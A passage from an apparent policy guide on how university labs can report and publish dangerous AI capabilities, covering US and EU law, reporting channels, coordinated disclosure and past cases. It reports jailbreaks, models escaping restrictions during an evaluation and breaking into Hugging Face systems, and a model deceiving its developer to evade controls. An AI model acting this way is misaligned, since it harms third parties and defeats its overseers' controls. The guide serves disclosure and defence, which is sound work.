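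| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Providers of general-purpose models, presumptively above 10^25 operations | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the EU's voluntary code of practice, depending on the harm | Models solely for scientific research | In force; under the Act's timetable, the Commission can impose fines from August 2026 |

Even a lab bound by SB 53 would not have to report a finding like the student's as an incident, because the law's definition of an incident doesn't include a dangerous ability that nobody has yet used. Large companies disclose such abilities in summaries of their risk assessments instead. The definition covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen weights or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially raises the risk of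 catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Both states must also give the public a way to report incidents. An academic who sees a company's model cause serious harm could use California's channel, but the state is required to review only developers' reports, not the public's. A written report to the company might have more effect. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that had received a well-documented report of a dangerous ability would find it harder to deny the ability and then claim that the denial was reasonable and in good faith.

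The thresholds may change, because California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and it must consider input from academics. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California carries out the law will matter well beyond the state.

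### The June order and the bills in Congress

The main federal arrangement is formally voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, calls for agencies to develop a classified set of tests for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order says that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence for developing or publishing a model.

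The order sets no minimum size for a developer, so a university whose model is unusually good at hacking could presumably ask for an assessment. The order doesn't help the student, because it doesn't mention biology and the tests concern computer security.

Three proposals in Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December, when none was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which the three journalists say would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators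 inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

These bills would probably impose few direct duties on universities because they target advanced models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act scaled its duties to the developer's size, and one of its sponsors told Ripon Advance that it focused on a handful of companies (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Universities might notice the indirect effects more. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations to verify companies' models, and university groups have the expertise to do this. Any of the three bills would also create a federal office with a reason to read an academic's report and the power to act on it.

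The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would give a company a reason to fix a flaw that an academic reports, but it may make the company reluctant to receive the report, since a record of the warning could help somebody sue.

### Who can do something about the hazard?

For a hosted model, the lab should normally tell the developer first, because nobody else can change the model or its filters. Reporting to the developer may be difficult, though. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reviewed the channels for reporting jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete one in August 2026. Both companies pay for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,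 but researchers have to be accepted onto a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they need permission to tell anyone else. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model is better for academics, though it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with the company, and tell other companies whose models have the same problem. By contrast, xAI sent only an automated reply when Barton-Cooper emailed its safety address in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. Good connections help only somewhat. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release, finds that companies listen but dispute how serious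 a flaw is and set their own timetable for fixing it.

A government institute can test a finding, sometimes with help from people who have security clearances, and can raise it with several companies at once. The obvious choices are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute. Neither was set up to take reports from the public, so a lab will probably have to find a staff member there who works on the subject. The lab should ask how the institute will store the report, who else will see it and whether freedom of information law could make it public. Neither institute is a regulator, which makes an informal conversation easier. The SAFE AI draft would change that for CAISI by letting it require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

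Cyber emergency teams are the best-organised recipients for reports of software flaws. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports from outsiders since 1988. It can do little about a protein model, but for a software flaw it finds the affected vendors, helps to coordinate a fix and withholds the details until the fix is ready. A lab that goes to CERT/CC gives up some control over timing but no longer has to find and persuade every vendor itself.

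If a language model finds a flaw in one program, the lab can go straight to the program's maintainers, who can repair it. Many projects publish a security contact or accept private reports through the site that hosts their code. Maintainers are often volunteers and may have seen too many bad reports, so a lab should reproduce the flaw before reporting it to anyone. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used curl project, stopped paying for reports in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-generated ones. The legal risk is small if the lab tested its own copy of the software, but much larger if it tested somebody else's running system.

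If a university lab's model breaks into someone else's system during a test, the lab should tell the system's owner immediately, before it works out what the incident means. A smaller organization might not notice the intrusion on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped their restrictions during an internal evaluation and broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosted data for the test. According to Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity itself, and the two companies then investigated together.

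The funder can find experts, pay for extra testing and allow a delay, though it can seldom fix the problem itself. Every grant has a programme officer the lab can call. The funder can also suspend the work. The July 2026 policy requires quick notice only of certain research with biological agents. If neither that policy nor the grant's terms require notice, the supervisor can reasonably wait until the group knows whether the result is real.

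### Finders, coordinators and defenders

The lab in these examples has to work out for itself who might help. In June 2024, O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a system that would do this for it, based on the way security researchers report software flaws. They developed it through interviews with 66 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. It would work as follows:

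1. A "finder" discovers a dangerous capability and reports it to the model's developer and to a central "coordinator". The finder may be a company, a contracted tester, a government evaluator or an independent academic.
2. The coordinator decides which reports matter and passes them to "defenders", who can do something about the danger. These include government agencies, AI companies, firms that rent out computing power and firms that make DNA to order.
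3. The defenders check the finding. For a serious one, the agency responsible for that kind of risk brings the others together in a working group.
4. They put countermeasures in place before the public learns of the capability.

In their invented example, a company finds halfway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The agency confirms the result while the company tightens security around the model. The government and the company then use the model to find and repair weaknesses. As a result, when a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

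This works only if potential attackers don't know that the capability exists, or can't get hold of a model that has it. Both conditions hold in the example. If the student had already posted her weights, secrecy and speed would help less, because anyone who ran the same benchmark could find the same result. O'Brien and colleagues include a similar case, in which someone improves an open-source biological design tool. Reporting is less useful in that case, but it lets governments follow the progress of such tools and gradually prepare countermeasures, such as DNA screening that doesn't depend only on a sequence's resemblance to known pathogens.

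The proposal would not cost much. In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a shorter version for policymakers, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) estimate $8 million a year for 15 staff and 100 to 1,000 reports, or roughly $8,000 to $80,000 per report. They would put the coordinator in BIS because at the time it already received reports from AI companies. This looks like a poor choice for academics, because a researcher who isn't sure whether she has broken the export rules will hesitate to send the details to the agency that enforces them. Kraprayoon and colleagues note that companies may worry less about reporting to CAISI's predecessor, which was not a regulator. They also suggest a coordinator outside government, such as at the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs CERT/CC.

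In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments to protect researchers who test their models. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules for disclosure. A technical safe harbour would protect the same researchers from losing their accounts. For example, companies could let universities or other independent bodies vouch for researchers in advance, and offer a fair appeal to anyone suspended. Both commitments are necessary, because a company can end a research project without suing, by closing an account.

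Their later paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposes a standard form for reporting flaws. It would record which version of the system the researcher tested and when, what happened, how to reproduce it, and which policy the behaviour seems to break. The version and date matter because a company can easily dismiss a screenshot that lacks them. Companies would accept such reports on a wide range of flaws, and a coordination centre would pass them to other developers whose models might share the problem.

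Two and a half years after the first proposal, parts of it exist. The June executive order told agencies to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to check software flaws and coordinate repairs. The AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure would take part voluntarily. In July 2026, researchers from six universities, including MIT, Stanford and Princeton, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has published a common scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, have agreed to exchange information.

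Nearly all the new reporting systems handle flaws in software or safeguards, and they have no obvious place for a report that an academic protein model is unusually good at ranking toxins. The federal rule that made companies report dangerous capabilities is also gone, along with the 2023 executive order that contained it. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade reports. There is even less to build on outside the United States. IAPS's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, the publisher's summary of the 2024 proposal, acknowledges that the proposal covers only American companies, law and government.

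### Three cases of telling someone first

SecureBio's test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows how a good arrangement between tester and developer can get a problem fixed before release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers received access on 26 October 2026 and sent preliminary findings four days later. One test asked the model for help getting hazardous DNA orders past suppliers' checks. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, earlier models had refused every such request, but an early version of the new model refused only 2.1%. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, and its corrected model refused all the requests in this test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published a summary on 2 December.

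Ordinary users were never exposed to this fault because the versions with full safeguards refused every request. The fault still mattered because somebody might get past the filters, and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted customers. The process was quick because the company had invited the test, wanted to launch and had staff waiting for the answer. SecureBio also chose its own methods and was able to publish. An academic who finds the same fault a month after release is in a weaker position, and most companies have no agreed channel for reporting it.

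*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes tests that Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign ran without an invitation. They gave language models the public descriptions of 15 known flaws in real software and tested whether the models could exploit them. GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws, while every other model they tried and two standard scanning tools exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7%. The group told OpenAI before publishing and, at the company's request, left the prompts out of the paper, though it offered to share them with people who asked.

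It made sense to tell the developer first, because the capability was in its model. Telling the software's maintainers would have added nothing, because they already knew about the flaws. It is less clear how much the group achieved by withholding the prompts, since the paper described a simple system and the underlying ability was available to every GPT-4 customer. But withholding them had almost no downside for the group, and it meant that the least skilled attackers had to do some work of their own.

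In the latest case, the results are dangerous even without access to the model that produced them. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding the methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected.

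No single maintainer could have repaired those weaknesses. A cryptographic method may be built into thousands of products, and telling all their makers would effectively make the weaknesses public. A government can press many organisations to act at once. The day before the companies made their statement, Hashim and colleagues reported that the NSA was already urging immediate upgrades. The drawback is that outsiders can't check the finding or judge which systems to replace first. A university group with a similar result could follow the same order, but it would need an introduction to the right officials, which most mathematics departments don't have.

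### When telling someone could backfire

Governments don't always repair the flaws they learn about. The NSA knew of a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and used it for spying. After the agency's tools leaked, criminals and hostile states used the flaw in the 2017 attacks, one of which shut down parts of Britain's health service. US agencies have a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, so a researcher who reports only to the government may be supplying a weapon. Officials can also react more strongly than the finder intended, as they did in June 2026 when a report about Fable 5's safeguards led to the export directive.

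The lab can partly protect itself by telling whoever can fix the flaw no later than it tells the government. A software flaw loses most of its value to a spy agency once the vendor has a patch. This doesn't work for the cryptographic weaknesses, where the lab has to rely more on officials. It can still ask that allied governments be told too, because an agency would find it hard to hide a flaw that another country has confirmed. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, publicly confirmed that the cryptographic discovery was new and valid, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

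Companies can punish testers more directly. Probing a model for harmful output breaks most companies' terms of use, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that testers may not be protected, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that protect security researchers. The June order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That shouldn't affect a lab that tests only machines it owns or has permission to attack, but the lab should get that permission in writing.

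The lab's best protection is to ask the company for research access before testing. If the company refuses, the lab may be able to answer its question with an open-weight model. The university's lawyers, and not just the student who wants to start work, should read any non-disclosure agreement carefully. Companies have good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret, but an agreement that forbids all publication without the company's consent could stop the lab from warning other developers. It might also make the lab ineligible for the fundamental research exclusion from export controls. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a narrower agreement that keeps full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, lets researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed, and always allows them to inform governments and other affected companies.

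Punishing people who report a hazard, or companies that admit to one, could also teach others to keep quiet. O'Brien and colleagues found that testers could face legal trouble for the result itself, for instance if a model worked out classified nuclear information and the tester held it without authorisation. A lab that suspects this has happened should stop, avoid copying the output and call the university's lawyers before sending anything. Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be companies hiding flaws because they expected a report to trigger penalties or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, where firms have reasons to come forward and face consequences if they don't. University researchers so far have neither these incentives nor these consequences, so whether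 anyone hears of a finding depends mostly on their conscience and persistence.

Reporting a hazardous ability in an open-weight model can still help, even though nobody can recall the model. The original developer can warn users and leave the ability out of the next version. A hosting site can stop offering the files, and firms that rent out computing power can refuse to run the model, although neither step removes existing copies. If the hazard is biological, the most useful recipients may be the companies that make DNA, because they can improve their screening whatever happens to the model. Since anyone can get the weights, the remaining protection is that few people know what the model can do. The lab should therefore tell fewer people than it would about a closed model, and give each of them only the information they need.

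The student may face this version of the problem even though her weights are private. If her tests show that the public model she started from ranks toxins nearly as well as hers, the hazard is in a model that many other groups have already downloaded. She should then tell its developers and a government institute, who can repeat the test without her ranked list. If only her version has the ability, outsiders have nothing to fix yet, and she can spend the three weeks with the toxicologist.

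## How much of the finding should be published?

The student's paper is about enzyme stability, and its main result doesn't depend on the toxicity benchmark. She could submit the paper on time and leave the benchmark out. But another group with similar data could train a similar model and run the same test, and people who screen DNA orders might want to know what that group would find. She and her supervisor have to decide how much of the benchmark result to share, when, and with whom.

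The decision isn't all or nothing, as Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, point out after reviewing how biologists, computer security researchers and nuclear scientists handle sensitive findings. The main options are:

| Option | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Replication, credit, and defenders whom the lab didn't know about | Attackers get the method too |
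| Delay, then publish everything | Time for someone to fix the problem | A rival may publish first, and the wait achieves little if no fix is coming |
| Publish the results without methods or data | The details that a copier most needs | Readers can't check the work, and experts may fill the gap anyway |
| Publish only the fact that the capability exists | The recipe, while still warning defenders | Attackers learn that it is worth trying, and readers have to trust the lab |
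| Give the details to checked readers | Some outside scrutiny and defensive work | Someone has to vet the readers and guard the files |
| Publish nothing | The whole finding, until someone else makes it | No warning, no credit, and no check on whether the lab is right |

Wasil and colleagues think a lab that is very unsure should take into account that publishing, unlike withholding, can't be undone. This is a good reason to start with the more restrictive option, provided the lab sets a date to revisit the decision. Otherwise a three-month delay can become permanent because nobody remembers to end it.

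Publishing only the fact that a model has a hazardous capability is riskier than it looks. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. In the student's case, the fact reveals little because a public benchmark for ranking toxic proteins already implies that models can rank them.

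### The bird flu papers

The dispute over Ron Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript began in the United States as an argument about redaction and later reached the Dutch courts as an argument about an export licence. In October 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, received his manuscript and one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Each described a virus that could spread through the air between ferrets.

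The board's members argued for more than five weeks, in hundreds of emails and over 24 hours of conference calls, according to *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a Nature article reprinted in Scientific American. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions and give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. The board had never recommended such a restriction before. It had no legal authority over the journals, but the US health department adopted its advice in December. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked redaction on principle but decided the experiments were too easy to repeat.

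The plan failed because nobody had worked out how to decide who counted as approved, send them the data and stop them passing it on. When the board met again in March 2012, NIH director Francis Collins told its members that export controls and other countries' freedom of information laws made it impossible to set up such a system quickly. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where bird flu had ruined poultry farmers, might also see redaction as rich countries keeping useful information to themselves, which could endanger a new international agreement on sharing flu samples. The board could now recommend only full publication or none.

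The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The revised manuscripts did not appear to enable misuse in the near term, the data might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and preparing for a pandemic required countries to share information freely. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data could enable misuse immediately, while most of the benefits would come much later.

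Hardly anyone was happy with the result. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, said that everyone had hated the redaction plan, including the government that had to run it. Yet he and several colleagues thought controlled access would have been the best choice if it had been available, and the whole board called for a way to provide it in future. David Relman, who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that he had too little time to assess new data. The board also had a conflict of interest, because the NIH ran it and had funded both the research and some members' own work. One member, Michael Imperiale, admitted that this had crossed his mind before he voted for publication.

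The benefits are still disputed. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis from 2016, describes critics' arguments that a natural pandemic strain may differ from the laboratory one, that surveillance is too weak to catch it in time, and that manufacturers are unlikely to stockpile a vaccine. No known attack has drawn on the papers, but such attacks are so rare that their absence is weak evidence of whether the board was right. The case shows more clearly that universities that want to share details only with vetted readers have to arrange the vetting before they have a manuscript.

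### GPT-2 and the toxic molecules

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but held back the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a paper and a small version of the model, then released larger versions in stages and the full one in November. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity, and others said it was keeping the model from the people who could build defences.

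By August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University had trained their own copy of GPT-2 and put it online. They had learned enough about the method from OpenAI's paper that they mainly needed computing power. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far.

The alarm about GPT-2 itself was probably false, since any free chatbot now writes better, but OpenAI couldn't have known that in February. The delay left other researchers without the largest model for nine months, and it gave outside groups time to study how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. But withholding the model kept it out of other hands for only about six months, until the copy from Brown appeared.

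In 2022 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug discovery company, reported that its software could propose toxic molecules but withheld their structures. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute, had invited a talk on how people could misuse AI in drug discovery. As a test, the company's Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, working with the biosecurity researcher Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, had the software look for toxic molecules. It proposed about 40,000 in under six hours. Their paper, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, reported that the software rated many of them as more toxic than the nerve agent VX. Ekins wrote in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that the company would never share the molecules and had not licensed the software to anyone.

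The article got a lot of press coverage, and an early critic thought it had scared people unnecessarily. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and said that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. This argument about uplift is fairly strong, because somebody with the skill to make a nerve agent could make a known one. The 40,000 molecules were also predictions that nobody had tested in the laboratory.

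Urbina and colleagues were right to withhold the structures, which would have helped attackers far more than readers. But withholding them also kept outside chemists from finding out how many of the 40,000 molecules were plausible, while the number was widely reported. A lab in this position could ask two or three independent toxicologists to examine a sample in confidence, and report their opinion next to the number.

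### When disclosure helps defenders more

Some of GPT-2's critics borrowed an argument from computer security, where researchers have long held that publishing a flaw makes everyone safer because it gets the flaw fixed. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined whether that argument applies to AI in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019). They reason that publication helps both attackers and defenders, so whether it makes people safer depends on which side gains more.

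Publishing a finding helps attackers little if they would have discovered the same thing anyway or lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders a lot if it brings in more people to look for a solution, a good solution exists, and that solution can spread quickly to everyone who needs it.

Software flaws usually do well on all of these. Attackers often find the same flaw independently, the vendor can write a patch, and millions of computers can install it overnight. Publication also puts pressure on reluctant vendors to fix the problem. AI research often does worse. A model that writes persuasive lies exploits the way people read, which nobody can patch. If a model can imitate voices, banks and families have to change how they check who is calling, which takes years. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that AI researchers can't assume that disclosure favours defence, and should draw their rules from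 a wider range of fields.

Comparisons with software security and biology can guide how much of an AI finding to publish, but they don't measure the risk, and the answer differs from one finding to another. A way around a hosted model's safeguards is much like a software flaw, because the company can change its filters for every user at once. A protein model that ranks toxins well is closer to biology, where a new defence may take years of laboratory work. Software security has also changed, because models such as Anthropic's Mythos now find serious flaws cheaply. A lab that keeps a flaw quiet should therefore expect somebody else to find it sooner than before.

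### Counting the exposed months

A simple model with invented numbers shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose that if the lab stays silent, attackers find the method themselves after r months and defences arrive after d0 months. People are exposed from the time attackers have the method until the defences arrive, which is

max(0, d0 − r) months.

If defences are in place before attackers have the method, no one is exposed. If the lab publishes, attackers have the method at once, and people are exposed for the d1 months it takes defences to arrive.

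| Invented case | r | d0 | d1 | Exposed if unpublished | Exposed if published | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication speeds up the defence a lot | 12 | 18 | 3 | 6 months | 3 months | Publish |
| Publication speeds it up only a little | 12 | 24 | 20 | 12 months | 20 months | Withhold |
| The same, but attackers already have the method | 0 | 24 | 20 | 24 months | 20 months | Publish |

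Publishing is better when it brings the defence forward by more than it brings the attackers forward (d0 − d1 > r). In the first case, it brings the defence forward by 15 months and the attackers by 12. In the second, it brings the defence forward by only four months.

If no defence will ever exist, exposure is permanent once it starts, and withholding the finding only delays it. Over five years, with r at 12, people are exposed for 48 months if the lab withholds the finding and 60 if it publishes. That 12-month delay is worth having, and publishing has no benefit on this measure. However, withholding gains no time if attackers already have the method.

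The lab can also tell the defenders privately. If they work as fast as they would have after publication, the defence in the first case arrives in month 3, nine months before the attackers find the method. Nobody is exposed, and the lab can publish once the defence is in place. In the second case, the exposure falls to 20 − 12 = 8 months, which is better than either silence or publication. This reasoning, which underlies coordinated disclosure, assumes that nobody leaks the method and that the lab knows whom to tell. The second condition is often harder to meet.

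The model treats every exposed month as equally dangerous, but anyone can use the method after publication, whereas an attacker who finds it alone may keep it to himself. If a month of exposure after publication is three times as dangerous, the first case becomes 9 for publishing against 6 for withholding, so withholding is safer. The model also treats r as known. Suppose instead that attackers are equally likely to have the method already or to need 24 months, which still averages 12. In the first case, withholding then leads to either 18 exposed months or none, an average of 9 instead of 6, so uncertainty about r makes withholding look worse.

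How much to publish also depends on the size of the harm, the ordinary scientific value of the work, and whether other labs have the same result. If five groups have made the same finding independently, the one most willing to publish decides for all of them. Researchers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it makes it worthwhile for the groups to talk privately before any of them publishes.

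Nobody can estimate r to the nearest month.

Even a rough guess helps, because it shows what the decision depends on. In the student's case, r is probably short because her model is easy to copy, but publishing the details would hardly speed up a defence. Under the decision model, withholding the details is the better choice, though it would probably gain only a little time.

### RAND's questions

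A lab that can't estimate months can still answer questions about its finding. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), which RAND published in October 2025, provides forms and a scoring system for this purpose. The RAND team wrote them for RAND's own biosecurity centre, which has to decide what to do with hazardous information that its research produces. The forms contain 26 questions in two parts. The table groups the questions and adds answers that the student might give.

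| What the forms ask | What the student might answer |
|---|---|
| Could the project reveal a new kind of hazardous information, add a new example of a known kind, or make an existing hazard worse? | Yes, it may make an existing hazard worse |
| What is the information, what harm could it do, who could use it, and how severe would the harm be? | A ranking of toxic variants; poisoning, not an outbreak; mainly a trained biochemist |
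| How will the team reduce the risk, and how does it plan to share the results? | Save the score and discard the list; a paper on enzyme stability in three weeks |
| What good could the information do, against this harm or in other ways? | Better screening of DNA orders; more stable enzymes |
| In more detail, how new is the information, and how easily could someone get it elsewhere? | It depends on how well the original public model does |
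| How likely are the risks? (four questions, each scored from 1 to 5) | Low to middling, after talking to the toxicologist |
| How well can existing measures, such as export controls, prevent misuse, detect it early and trace who did it? | "I don't know" for most of them |

If the answer to the first question is no, and the organisation's leaders agree, the team can skip most of the rest. The team submits the first part, which takes under 30 minutes, with the project proposal. The second part takes about an hour and is due within eight weeks of starting work and no later than the project's midpoint. At the end of the project, the team goes through both parts again before publishing, which is when it would catch a surprise like the student's.

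The scores for likelihood and for consequences each run from 1 to 5. The team averages them, converts the averages into "anchored" scores and uses those to place the project on a five-by-five grid. A low-risk project can go ahead without restriction. At intermediate risk, the team publishes its results without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive datasets. At high risk, it shares the results only with selected people who need them, and at critical risk it doesn't do the research. In RAND's example, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 put a study in the intermediate group.

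Atanda and colleagues warn against relying on the grid alone. It groups very small probabilities together, so a risk of 0.01% can get the same score as one of 1%, even though the expected harm is a hundred times smaller. They recommend particular care with unlikely but severe events, which include much of what a lab would worry about. Averages can also hide an extreme answer, since scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 average only 2, so the written answers matter more than the total.

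The organisation's leaders decide, and they can consult a panel of internal and outside experts on difficult cases. RAND calls this panel an independent review entity, but it only advises, and it isn't the committee that the federal policy of July 2026 requires. A university could adopt the forms almost unchanged for biology but would need to rewrite them for computer security. Somebody other than the project's leader should check the scores, because the leader wants to publish.

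### Journals, conferences and preprint servers

Publishers provide less of a check than a supervisor might hope. Philip Campbell, then editor of Nature, told a National Academies committee that the journal had decided in 2012 not to redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. He thought redaction would prevent proper peer review and follow-up work, and he doubted that a university could keep such details confidential. Six papers in 2015 and 2016 needed a technical risk assessment, and Nature rejected none of them on those grounds, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). Imperiale told the same committee that most editors and reviewers lack the training to recognise such work, and that expecting them to screen for it is unfair.

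Controlled access has since become more practical. A team led by Microsoft's chief scientist found that AI-designed proteins could get past the screening of DNA orders, and worked with the companies concerned on a fix before publishing.

Machine-learning conferences rely mainly on authors to report the risks of their own work. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 and a statement on social consequences in 2020, and other leading conferences followed. Its checklist asks about possible harms and about safeguards for releasing models or data that people could easily misuse, and reviewers can refer a paper for a separate ethics review. These questions make authors think about the problem, but authors answer them only when the work is finished.

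Preprint servers are the biggest gap because papers go online there before peer review. The biology server bioRxiv does a basic check for biosecurity risks. arXiv, the main server for computer science, has traditionally moderated papers for topic and quality, not for hazards, so if the student posted her paper there this week, very likely nobody would ask about toxins.

A proposal from the University of Oxford would have NeurIPS do more, though mainly about claims that a model is safe. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, object that the claims with the largest consequences are often the hardest to check. A company may report that outside testers found no serious help with weapons, and publish neither the test nor the threshold. They would have authors list every such claim, describe exactly which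 system they tested, and put the evidence in one of three tiers:

1. Public. The authors release the prompts, code and scoring rules, and can make the claim at full strength.
2. Controlled. Release would be dangerous, so a confidential panel examines the evidence and publishes a statement on whether it is adequate. The authors can make a strong but qualified claim.
3. Restricted. Even confidential review isn't possible. The authors can mention the result as context, but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

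The first year would need only new questions on the existing checklist. In the second, a panel of five to seven academics and staff from government AI institutes would examine at most five papers. The third year would add labels on accepted papers and penalties for misusing the tiers.

One could object that companies would publish elsewhere and that a panel could leak information or fall under their influence. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the credibility of peer review, and that fixed terms, access logs and a five-year rule on past collaborations would protect the panel. The first reply is weaker, because a company can reach governments and newspapers with a report on its own website. The rule on collaborations may also exclude many of the few people qualified to serve. But the third tier needs no panel, and any lab can adopt its principle now, which is to claim no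 more than outsiders can check.

That principle should apply to alarming claims as well as reassuring ones. The Fudan group's headline claim about self-replication went beyond what its experiment showed, and outsiders could see by how much only because the paper described the set-up in detail.

### What secrecy costs other people

Companies benefit when researchers keep findings quiet. The Oxford group cites a 2025 index in which AI developers averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency, and no major developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Researchers who accept a company's request to keep a finding quiet should therefore agree with the company on a date when the request expires.

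Controlled access also tends to favour people the gatekeepers already know. A well-known laboratory in Boston can provide references and name a biosafety officer within a day. A hospital in Jakarta may have neither, even though a new flu strain could reach its patients first. The gatekeepers can reduce this unfairness by publishing their criteria, answering requests within a fixed time and letting applicants appeal.

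Delaying publication hurts junior researchers most. Campbell worried that uncertainty about publication and credit would discourage young scientists from entering a field. Wasil and colleagues suggest that labs store sensitive findings in private repositories that record the date, so that a researcher can later prove she made the discovery first. That protects her claim, but it won't get her cited or hired. Her university can help more directly by letting examiners read a confidential thesis chapter and by counting the withheld work when she applies for a job.

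The student may not need any of this. She can submit the stability paper on time, leaving out the toxicity ranking and anything that implies the model is harmless. If the checks confirm her score, she can report it later in general terms, after the toxicologist and the people who could act on it have seen the details.

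## Should the model and its training data be released?

Releasing the weights of the student's model is a separate decision from publishing her paper, and a more serious one. A reader has to do some work to build a model from the paper, while anyone who downloads the weights has a working model. They can copy it, pass it on, and train it further for a purpose the student never considered. The essay *The Open-Weight Problem* quotes a warning that open-weight models can be "modified arbitrarily, used without oversight, and spread irreversibly".

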